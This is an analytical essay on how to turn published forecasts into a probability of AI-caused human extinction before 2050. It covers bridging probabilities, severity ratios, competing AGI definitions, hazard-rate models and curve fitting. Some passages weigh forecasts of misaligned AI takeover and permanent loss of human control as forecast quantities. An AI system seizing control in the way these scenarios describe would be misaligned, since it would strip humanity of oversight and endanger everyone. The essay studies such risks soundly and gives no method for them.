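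Yudkowsky tried to let people profit from predicting extinction by creating a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It resolves N/A in 2027, whatever has happened by then, and everyone gets back their mana, Manifold's play money. Until then, a trader who buys Yes at 8% and sells at 13% has more mana to use elsewhere on the site, so people who are worried about extinction can profit if others become more worried. The price was 13% in early 2025, compared with 5% in an ordinary Manifold market on the same outcome. The ordinary market may have been too low because its Yes holders could not collect. People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism may also have been more likely to find his market. Either way, traders in the N/A market are predicting other traders' opinions, and those opinions are never tested against the outcome.

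Another approach is to ask what probability forecasters will give in, say, five years, so that the question can resolve in 2031 instead of 2050. If they update rationally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. A forecaster who thinks the later figure is equally likely to be 2% or 6% should say 4% today. But nobody will report a probability in 2031 if extinction comes first, so that risk has to be added separately. The method also passes on any bias the later forecasters have.

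In one Manifold market, traders predict what experts in 2100 will think was the right probability, as of 2023, that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. The market stood at 38% with 17 traders. Pessimists can win if humanity survives, but they have to wait until 2100, and the experts will judge the 2023 risk knowing that humanity survived.

Sites based on reputation avoid the problem of tied-up capital, which is a common argument for them, but their scores still come late, if at all. AI Impacts, a research group, describes Metaculus as "reputation-based" rather than a market. Its users don't lock up money for decades, and a pessimist loses nothing by leaving a high forecast in place. However, Metaculus doesn't expect to resolve question 2513 until June 2101. Even then, there will be something to score only if an AI catastrophe has occurred, which has a probability of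 about 9% according to the community's figures (35% × 27%).

Forecasters disagree about how much this distorts Metaculus forecasts. One argument, made in the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, is that even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation to forecast low. The January 2025 figures give this some support, because a mean of 19.1% is possible only if several users entered high probabilities, although they may have been making a point. But if people don't expect to see their scores, the scores can't discourage careless guesses either. The forecasts may be sincere, but they haven't been tested by repeated scoring, as Metaculus forecasts of next year's events can be.

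The sources worth keeping for the target question are the three numbered Ragnarök questions, the question about AI and a population below 5,000, the LEAP experts' forecast for 2050, and the two AGI questions taken together. AIRO can be compared with the experts, and the question about the date of the last death can help with timing. The question about extinction after a fall below 400 million has only 44 forecasters, but it stays because it is the only source that directly covers the step from near-extinction to extinction. The 1% forecast for extinction from any cause can be used to check the result. The Manifold extinction markets are better left out of the calculation.

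## Translating the outcome: severity, cause and definitions

None of the sources worth keeping is about exactly the target event, so each needs at least one bridging probability. Deadlines raise separate problems, so for now we assume that the source and the target have the same deadline and differ only in the outcome, the cause or a definition.

### How the two events overlap

Write s for the source forecast P(S), a for P(T | S) and c for P(T | not S). The law of total probability then becomes

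P(T) = s × a + (1 − s) × c

How many of these numbers the forecaster has to supply depends on how the two events overlap.

When the target lies wholly inside the source, c is zero and P(T) = s × a. Even if a is unknown, P(T) can be no higher than s, so the LEAP experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 implies at most 2% for extinction by then. Such a ceiling is useful only if the source event is not much broader than the target. In the same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Extinction caused by AI would qualify, but few people put its probability above 62%, so this ceiling excludes very little.

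When every case of S is also a case of T, a is 1 and P(T) = s + (1 − s) × c. Suppose S is extinction by AI systems that have escaped human control, while T also includes people using AI to kill everyone. If s is 2% and c is 0.5%, P(T) is 2.49%. Without an estimate of c, the source forecast shows only that P(T) is at least 2%.

Often the two events overlap, but each can happen without the other. The forecaster then needs both a, the probability of the target event if the source event happens, and c, its probability if the source event doesn't happen. Without them, the source forecast s puts no bound on P(T). Knowing a alone helps little. If s is 5% and a is 20%, P(T) could be anything from 1% to 96%. When the source event is this unlikely, c also affects P(T) far more than a does. Raising a by one percentage point raises P(T) by 0.05 points, while raising c by one point raises it by 0.95.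 So most of the effort should go into estimating c, even though a is usually more interesting to argue about.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The 2022 tournament is a good source of severity ratios because the same people forecast both AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, a ratio of 0.18. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, a ratio of 0.25.

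Those ratios are fairly close, but the ones for 2050 are 0.04 and 0.22. For 2030 the superforecasters' medians were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 0.01. Subtracting the 2050 figures from those for 2100 leaves the risk in the second half of the century, where the ratios are 0.25 for superforecasters and 0.27 for experts. (This ignores catastrophes that start before 2050 and finish killing people after it.) The two groups therefore seem to agree about how deadly an AI catastrophe after 2050 would be, but they disagree about an earlier one, which is the kind the target question covers. The 37-fold gap between their forecasts of extinction by 2050 is the product of a factor of 6.8 from the experts' higher probability of catastrophe and a factor of 5.4 from their higher ratio.

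The choice of ratio can easily determine the final estimate. The table applies several ratios to the LEAP experts' 2% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

| Where the ratio comes from | Ratio | AI extinction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2050 | 0.04 | 0.08% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 (30% × 22%) | 0.07 | 0.13% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2100 | 0.18 | 0.36% |
| Tournament experts, 2050 | 0.22 | 0.44% |
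| Tournament experts, 2100 | 0.25 | 0.50% |
| The 2020 LessWrong forecast (6 / 9.7) | 0.62 | 1.2% |

The highest result is about fifteen times the lowest. The Metaculus ratio is probably too low for AI, because the 22% is a forecast of extinction after a collapse from any cause. The 2020 ratio depends on one person's intuition about the final step. The tournament experts' 2050 ratio is the best match for a panel of AI experts and a 2050 deadline, so 0.44% is a reasonable starting point. But those experts made their forecasts in 2022, and the LEAP panel is a different group.

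The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk may not carry over from one crowd to another, because it depends on the kinds of catastrophe each crowd has in mind. Suppose two crowds agree that an AI takeover that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone 50% of the time, and that a war or pandemic in which AI played a part would do so 2% of the time. If the first crowd attributes 40% of its catastrophe risk to takeovers and the rest to wars and pandemics, its ratio is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 21%. If the second attributes only 5% to takeovers, its ratio is about 4%. These numbers are invented, but the resulting ratios are close to the tournament's for 2050, even though the two crowds agree about how deadly each kind of catastrophe is. Multiplying the second crowd's probability of catastrophe by the first crowd's ratio would give a probability of extinction that neither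 crowd believes.

The arguments that tournament participants gave for low ratios also apply to some catastrophes better than others. Their most common argument was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to exterminate remote peoples than to exterminate raccoons. This is a good argument against extinction by an AI that kills people because they are in its way, but a weaker one against extinction by an AI that kills them as a side effect. A third team raised the possibility, for example, that an AI could release self-replicating machines whose emissions poison the atmosphere.

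Dividing one group median by another can also give a different result from taking the median of each person's ratio. Suppose three people give 1%, 4% and 20% for catastrophe, and 0.8%, 0.4% and 1% for extinction. The medians are 4% and 0.8%, which imply a ratio of 20%, but the individual ratios are 80%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 10%. It is better to compute each person's ratio first, as the institute did when it worked out what share of all catastrophe risk the LEAP experts attribute to AI. The tournament's raw data are public, so anyone who relies heavily on its ratios could do the same.

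Forecasts also vary within a group like "the experts". The organisers couldn't wait until 2050 to score forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The 20% of AI experts who did this best gave a median of 0.08% for AI extinction by 2050, compared with 1.1% for all the AI experts. The lower figure deserves more weight if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also make more accurate forecasts themselves. But the evidence for that comes from short-range questions, and predicting other people's opinions may not be the same skill as predicting extinction.

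### What counts as caused by AI

The title of Metaculus question 1495 refers to an "AI failure-mode", which excludes an AI weapon that works as its owners intended. Anyone who forecasts on the title's wording will therefore give too low a probability for the target. The written criteria include such weapons, but the word "principally" still makes the criteria narrower than the target. For example, a nuclear war could start over a border and become total because AI systems have shortened the time for deciding whether to launch. The target counts the resulting extinction if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI, but someone could fairly argue that AI was not the principal cause.

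The LEAP question has the same problem, since it covers a catastrophe that AI "directly" causes. The target is therefore not entirely inside the LEAP event, and c is not zero. If extinctions that AI causes only indirectly have a probability of 0.1%, the estimate rises from 0.44% to about 0.54%.

The "but for" wording of lbiii's question is closest to the target. However, the question counts AI involvement only in the year before the population falls below 5,000, so it could exclude a slow collapse that AI set off several years earlier, which would make its probability lower than the target's. It also counts outcomes with a few thousand survivors, which the target does not, and this raises its probability.

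A "but for" test also covers more events as AI spreads. If AI systems run the power grids, hospitals and early-warning radars of 2045, almost any disaster that year might have been extremely unlikely without them. Some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is already becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and considered the other risks substantial in their own right. The median expert attributed 67% of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. An even looser wording would count any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 might then count as an AI catastrophe, even if no AI took part, because a well-designed AGI would have prevented it.

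"Misaligned takeover" differs from the target in both cause and outcome. Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety gave a 25% probability to a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, conditional on no catastrophe occurring before AI capable of a takeover exists. This event is narrower than the target because it excludes people using AI to kill, but broader because it includes takeovers that leave most people alive. Since the two events only partly overlap, the forecaster needs both a and c. If everyone dies in 30% of takeovers, and AI causes extinction in 1% of cases without a takeover, the probability of AI extinction by 2100 is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 1% = 8.25%.

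Samotsvety put the risk of an AI takeover at 25%, while the tournament's superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Some of the gap could come from the difference in wording. If only half of takeovers killed more than 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe, Samotsvety's figure would imply a 12.5% risk of catastrophe from takeovers alone. That is still nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, so most of the gap looks like real disagreement.

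Estimating the risk from AI with a forecast that covers every cause requires multiplying it by AI's share of the risk at the same severity. Superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. AI's share of the risk therefore grows steeply with the number of deaths. Multiplying a forecast of extinction from any cause by AI's share of catastrophes, such as LEAP's 67%, would probably give an estimate that is too low.

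The cleanest way to measure how a question's stated cause affects forecasts is to ask the same people two versions. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people in the field: how much existential risk comes from a shortage of technical safety research, and how much comes from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. The wordings are similar, but only the second would clearly cover a case in which a company ignored excellent safety research and deployed a system that destroyed humanity.

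### From extinction to existential catastrophe

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so its probability is a floor:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(permanent and drastic loss with survivors)

Questions about death tolls can't supply the second term, as the 2020 forecaster found. People also disagree about which outcomes with survivors count as catastrophes. Some AI safety researchers think that a permanent loss of human control need not be a catastrophe if human values survive. Permanence is another obstacle, because nobody in 2050 could verify that humanity would never recover.

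One solution is to define existential catastrophe by measurable outcomes. In its study of concerned and sceptical participants, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or the economy. A commenter who expected AI takeover thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from takeover. The commenter reasoned that a takeover would probably come with a massively growing economy, and that whoever held power would keep some humans alive. Multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four would still be a mistake, because the resulting 80% would combine that group's belief that AI is likely to cause a collapse with the commenter's belief that collapse is an unusual result of takeover.

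The study also shows how much severity ratios can differ between groups. Participants estimated the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. If nearly all existential catastrophes by the study's definition would involve deaths on that scale, dividing each group's probability of existential catastrophe by its median gives a severity ratio of 0.63 for the concerned group (20% / 32%) and 0.12 for the sceptics (0.12% / 1%).

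Converting a forecast of existential catastrophe into one of extinction is simpler, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Metaculus question 12840 gives a 28% existential risk if AGI arrives in the 2030s. The extinction risk is then 14% if extinction makes up half of that risk, and 7% if it makes up a quarter. The question doesn't specify the share, so the forecaster has to find or guess it.

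### What counts as AGI

Estimating the probability of extinction from an AGI forecast also requires the probabilities of extinction with and without AGI. Both depend on how AGI is defined, and current definitions differ a great deal.

Two Metaculus questions define general AI differently. Anthony's question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of the SAT (the American college admission exam) and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Barnett's question about general AI is more demanding. As reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, it requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, and to average at least 90% on a large set of knowledge questions. The system must also pass a programming test and, given suitable robotic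 hardware, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the LEAP panel as a commercially available system that outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote on the same page instead describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which sounds harder to achieve.

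The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones closer to AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

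| Milestone | How anyone would know | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four short tests | Median Sept 2027 (middle half Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Four harder tests, one of them physical | Median Nov 2030 (middle half March 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| AGI (LEAP experts) | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065) |
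| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would prefer it to the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | It beats top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Metaculus dates are from about the middle of 2026, the LEAP forecasts from April and May, and the last two rows from November.

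LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing AGI exists before 2100. The forecast probability of that is 80%, so the probability of AGI before 2050 is only about 40%. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, and their conditional median was 2047.

Definitions explain only part of the spread in the table. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, not just the 90th percentile, so on ability alone it should arrive no earlier than LEAP's AGI. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave it about an even chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's requirements about cost, sale to the public and the panel's agreement could delay its date by some years, but probably not by decades. A more likely explanation is that the two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress.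 The groups also had different evidence. The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts was a new estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Adding a fixed number of years doesn't convert a forecast for one definition into a forecast for another, because the gap between them can change. In October 2025, the Metaculus medians were August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI, a gap of about six years. By mid-2026 the first had barely moved and the second was nearly three years earlier, so the gap had halved.

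The tournament gives more evidence that the label "AGI" is unreliable. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. A survey afterwards defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and they gave only a 13% probability that it would arrive by 2070. They gave 3.75% for "transformative AI" by the same year, defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year. The definition also affected estimates of the risk. The median expert gave a 6% probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, but 3% if transformative AI did. A forecaster who combined the probability of one milestone with the risk from the other could be wrong by a factor of two or more because of the mismatched definitions alone.

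The 2023 survey of AI researchers had already shown an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, so the milestone is more likely than not to arrive before the target's deadline only under the first wording. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists mostly of tasks. Perhaps people who think about occupations picture a surgeon or a judge and imagine everything that could go wrong, while "tasks" sound small and easy to automate. The dates themselves are outdated, since the researchers gave them before three years of very rapid progress, but the survey still suggests that some of the difference between two AGI forecasts may come from the wording alone.

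### Why AGI and danger can come apart

All these definitions describe abilities, and a system can have the required abilities without being dangerous. The Metaculus tests are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to carry out a plan that takes months, which a takeover would probably require. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* addresses a similar doubt. Its traders gave a 76% probability that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolves Barnett's question AGI. With only seven traders this is weak evidence, but markets on how two definitions relate are rare. Metaculus users also expect a delay between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a median of 28 months and a middle half running from about 8 months to nearly ten years. And a very capable system might do what people want. The latest community prediction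 in Anthony's list for human extinction five years after AGI is 1%.

AI could also become dangerous before it meets a given definition of AGI. A system could design pathogens or break into military networks without being able to build a model Ferrari, as one definition requires. LEAP's definition covers only systems that are for sale, so a company could lose control of an internal model that never counted as AGI. A system that cost six times as much as human workers wouldn't count either, though its price would hardly matter if it were trying to seize power.

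The LEAP experts' forecasts place serious harm well before AGI. If the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, the median expert sees an even chance that it happens by 2035. The panel most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI. Some members argued that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. These views are a reason not to set c to zero when the source event is the arrival of AGI, though they don't make extinction before AGI likely.

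## Translating the deadline

Most of the Metaculus forecasts run to 2100, but the target question ends on 1 January 2050. To convert them, we have to estimate how much of the risk comes before 2050. As an example, we'll use the 2020 forecaster's 6% probability of AI-caused extinction before 2100, and treat it as if it were made on 1 January 2027.

Two functions describe when an event might happen. The cumulative distribution, F(t), is the probability that it happens before date t. It never falls as t gets later, and it levels off below 100% if the event might never happen. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard from today until t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and

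F(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t))

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, uses this formula and warns that a hazard is a rate, not a probability. A hazard of 10% a year for ten years gives H = 1 but a probability of only 63%, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't already happened.

### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is the same every year. There are 73 years from 1 January 2027 to the start of 2100, and 23 to the start of 2050, so

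P(before 2050) = 1 − (1 − P(before 2100))^(23/73)

If the hazard is constant, a 6% risk over the 73 years before 2100 implies a risk of 1 − 0.94^(23/73), or about 1.9%, over the first 23 years. The hazard is about 0.085% a year. Multiplying 6% by 23/73 also gives 1.9%, but this shortcut gives too low a figure when the risk is large. For a 75% risk before 2100, the formula gives 35% and the shortcut gives 24%.

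Forecasts with several deadlines show whether the assumption is reasonable. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities for an earlier and a later deadline, the average annual hazard between the deadlines is ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] divided by the number of years separating them. The table applies this formula to the medians from the 2022 tournament and from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, treating each deadline as the end of the stated year.

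| Forecast | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.00001% a year | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Tournament experts, AI extinction | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe if progress is slow | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe if progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The hazard isn't constant in any of the rows. The superforecasters' hazard keeps rising, the experts' hazard in the second and third rows rises and then falls, and the hazard under rapid progress is steady until 2050 and then halves. Checking a constant hazard against only one earlier date can miss this. Starting from the tournament experts' 3% for 2100, a constant hazard implies 1.1% for 2050, which matches their forecast exactly. But it also implies 0.3% for 2030, when their median was 0.02%, according to Hadshar.

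### What would make the hazard rise or fall

Assuming a constant hazard makes sense for asteroids, which are no more likely to hit the Earth in one decade than in another. The danger from AI depends on what AI systems can do and how well people control them, and both are changing.

Three economic models from late 2026 split the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from operating systems at a given level of capability, and it accumulates for as long as people keep operating them. Step hazard comes from moving to a higher level, so it depends on how much capability is gained. Safety knowledge reduces both. With C for capability, v for the speed at which it grows and S for the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

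e^(−S) × [h(C) + k(C) × v]

where h(C) is the state hazard and k(C) is the step hazard per unit of capability. The catastrophe in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is a permanent loss of human control, so its numbers don't apply directly to extinction. In its main scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of capability development. That is an assumption rather than a finding, but if it is roughly right, the calendar dates of the risk depend mostly on when AI passes through that second half.

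A pause could change the hazard suddenly. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year, half state hazard and half step hazard. Pausing development would remove the step hazard at once and leave 1%. In one case in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. After a year's pause, the state hazard would be about 0.36%, and resuming at the old speed would bring the total to about 0.72%. Slowing development without stopping it has a less obvious effect, because safety knowledge has more time to grow before each new level, but people also spend longer at each level, which adds state hazard.

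Economists have given reasons to expect either a rising or a falling hazard. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds the same amount to it every year. If the hazard rises this way from zero in 2027, a 6% probability before 2100 implies 0.6% before 2050. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that growth can lower risk by speeding up technical solutions and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. If the hazard halves every ten years, the same 6% implies 4.8% before 2050. *The Economics of p(doom)* cautions, however, that the extra spending on safety may never happen if the values of advanced AI are locked in before people recognise the danger.

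The hazard can also appear to fall because nobody knows what it is. In code discussed under *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, the yearly probability of war has its own distribution. To apply this to AI, suppose there is a 6.2% chance that we live in a dangerous world, where the hazard is 5% a year, and that otherwise the hazard is zero. The risk before 2100 is still about 6%, but the risk before 2050 is 4.2%. Most of the risk comes early, even though the hazard is constant in each possible world, because in a dangerous world the catastrophe would probably happen before 2050. Someone whose 6% mostly reflects doubt about whether AI is dangerous at all should therefore not use the constant-hazard formula.

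### Using a date distribution

If forecasters have given dates for the event, conditional on it happening, we can use those dates instead of assumptions about the hazard. As in the 2020 example, we multiply the probability for 2100 by the share of the dates before 2050. With an illustrative share of 70%, the 6% becomes 4.2%, more than twice the constant-hazard answer.

Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) collects forecasts of such dates. In October 2025, the median was April 2036 and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2029 to December 2051. January 2050 is just before the upper quartile, so a little under 75% of the distribution falls before it. Spreading the probability between the median and the upper quartile evenly over those years gives 72%, and 6% × 72% = 4.3%.

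The question about the date of the last human death is closer to the target, but it covers extinctions up to 2300. Its median of February 2046 and upper quartile of 2086 imply that roughly 52% of the dates fall before 2050 and perhaps 78% before 2100. The share of pre-2100 extinctions that happen before 2050 is therefore 52 / 78, or about 67%, and applying it to the 6% forecast for 2100 gives 4.0%. Using the 52% directly would give 3.1%, which is too low because it assigns part of the 6% to years after 2100. Counting only extinctions before 2100 also explains much of the ten-year gap between the two questions' medians, because it moves the median date of the last death to around 2040.

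The result depends heavily on whose dates the forecaster uses:

| Assumption about timing | Share before 2050 | 6% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters' medians | 8% | 0.5% |
| Hazard rising steadily from zero | 10% | 0.6% |
| Constant hazard | 32% | 1.9% |
| Tournament experts' medians | 37% | 2.2% |
| LEAP experts' medians, slow or rapid progress | 50% | 3.0% |
| Metaculus, date of an AI catastrophe | 72% | 4.3% |
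| Hazard halving every ten years | 81% | 4.8% |

The highest answer is about ten times the lowest, even though they all use the same total risk. The superforecasters' share is probably too low now, since they gave their dates before ChatGPT was released. The Metaculus share is weak for a different reason: it gives about equal weight to everyone who answers a question about dates, including people who think the catastrophe is almost impossible. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% risk, with 80% of it before 2050, and another gives a 0.2% risk, with 20% of it before 2050. The average of their shares is 50%, but 79% of their combined risk comes before 2050. Ideally, the same people would estimate both the total and the dates, so that each person's dates could be weighted by their estimate of the risk.

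### Fitting a curve to a few published points

Many forecasters publish probabilities for only two or three years, and 2050 may not be one of them. A common solution is to draw a smooth curve through the known points and read off the probability for the missing year.

Epoch AI, a research group, filled such gaps with gamma distributions in its 2023 review of AI timelines. A gamma distribution describes a waiting time and has two parameters, a shape and a scale. The method first converts each year that has a published probability into a waiting time from the date of the forecast. A computer then searches for the shape and scale that bring the curve's probabilities closest to the published ones, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences. The fitted curve gives a probability for any other year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) fitted a curve for each person in a survey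 of AI experts and then averaged the curves. AI Impacts did the same for its 2022 survey, and Epoch copied the procedure from AI Impacts.

For example, Holden Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to the last two figures and ignored the first. A gamma curve starting in 2022, with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 167 years, passes through both points and matches Epoch's published 24% for 2030 and 44% for 2050.

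Other curves pass through the same two points, and the table compares the gamma curve with two of them. One is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The other has a constant hazard but leaves a 26% chance that transformative AI never arrives.

| Curve | 2030 | 2036 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 24% | 32% | 44% | 50% | 67% | 93% |
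| Log-normal | 18% | 27% | 43% | 50% | 67% | 88% |
| Constant hazard, 26% never | 16% | 25% | 42% | 50% | 67% | 74% |

The choice of curve matters a lot in the tails but hardly at all for 2050, because a known point is only ten years away. By 2300 the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived is 7% on the first curve and 26% on the last, and nothing Karnofsky published decides between them. The early tail of the gamma curve in particular looks wrong, because it gives 32% for 2036, and someone who believed that would be unlikely to write "more than 10%". Epoch itself warned that the extrapolation would miss important parts of Karnofsky's beliefs. The early tail also matters out of proportion to its size, because Metaculus users think AGI is more dangerous if it comes soon.

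A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three known points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that minimising squared differences often produced a curve that fitted two points well and the third poorly. In the worst cases, the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had put the event at 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared differences treat that as an error of ten percentage points, although the odds are thousands to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Adamczewski recommends either log loss, a measure of fit that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or a flexible curve that passes through every point.

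Neither change made much difference to the average of the whole survey, since most of the gamma fits were acceptable. But a forecaster fitting a curve to a single forecast has no other respondents to average out a bad fit. The forecaster can check how much the choice of curve matters by fitting two or three kinds and comparing their values for the deadline. If the values differ much, the published points don't determine the answer, and the forecaster should give a range.

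### From AGI dates to extinction dates

A date distribution for AGI has to be adjusted for delay, because extinction would come some time after AGI. Without that adjustment, the estimate counts every AGI that arrives in December 2049 as if it could kill everyone before 2050.

The calculation that adds a random delay to a random date is called a convolution. It goes through each period in which AGI might arrive and multiplies its probability by the chance that the delay is short enough:

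P(extinction before t) = r × sum over periods of [P(AGI in the period) × P(the delay ends before t)]

Here r is the probability that AGI eventually causes extinction, given that it arrives. Extinction caused by AI that never counts as AGI needs a separate term.

For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the rest of the 2020s, 40% in the 2030s, 15% in the 2040s, and 15% later or never. Suppose also that if AGI causes extinction, there is a 60% chance it does so in the decade it arrives, 30% in the next, and 10% in the one after that.

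| AGI arrives | Probability | Extinction in the 2020s | 2030s | 2040s | Total before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 30% | 18% | 9% | 3% | 30% |
| 2030s | 40% | – | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| 2040s | 15% | – | – | 9% | 9% |
| All | 85% | 18% | 33% | 24% | 75% |

The 75% still has to be multiplied by r. If r is 4%, the probability of extinction before 2050 is 3.0%, compared with 3.4% if we ignore the delay. (The example keeps r the same for every decade, a simplification that a chain of conditional forecasts can remove.)

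The table also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If slow progress both postponed AGI and lengthened the delay, fewer of the late arrivals would meet the deadline. For example, cutting the same-decade chance from 60% to 30% for AGI in the 2040s lowers the 75% to about 70%.

Good evidence about the delay is scarce. The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers part of it, the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The median forecast was 32.6 months in October 2025 and had fallen to 28.1 in Anthony's 2026 list of related questions. This delay should be added to the date distribution for weakly general AI, not to the later one for general AI. The time from superintelligence to the last death has to be added separately.

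The median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians, and it tends to be later when both distributions have long right tails. For example, two independent waits with constant hazards and medians of 7 years each have a combined median of about 17 years, not 14. Adding the medians here instead of convolving the distributions gives superintelligence in January 2030 (September 2027 for weakly general AI, plus 28 months), which may therefore be too early.

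Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree about the delay, judging by the tournament's follow-up survey. If AGI arrived by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of that risk comes at least 30 years after AGI. The experts gave 6% and 7%, placing nearly all of the risk before 2100. A forecaster who derives r from the superforecasters' 3% but assumes a delay of a few years would greatly overstate the risk that superforecasters see before 2050.

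### Misreading a date distribution

People often treat the median of a distribution as the date when its author expects the event. The main example in Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean between three and five. Replacing the distribution with its median in a calculation for 2050 would make such AI certain before the deadline, though Kokotajlo puts the probability below 90%. The same mistake with the LEAP experts' median of 2050 could turn a probability of about 40% into zero.

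An answer of "never" causes a different problem because it has no date. The expert survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) let respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". A median can count "never" as later than every year, but a mean has to leave it out. Surveys without such a box don't record these answers separately. Some participants in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) commented that their extreme answers meant "never", but a gamma curve fitted to such an answer turns it into a very late date.

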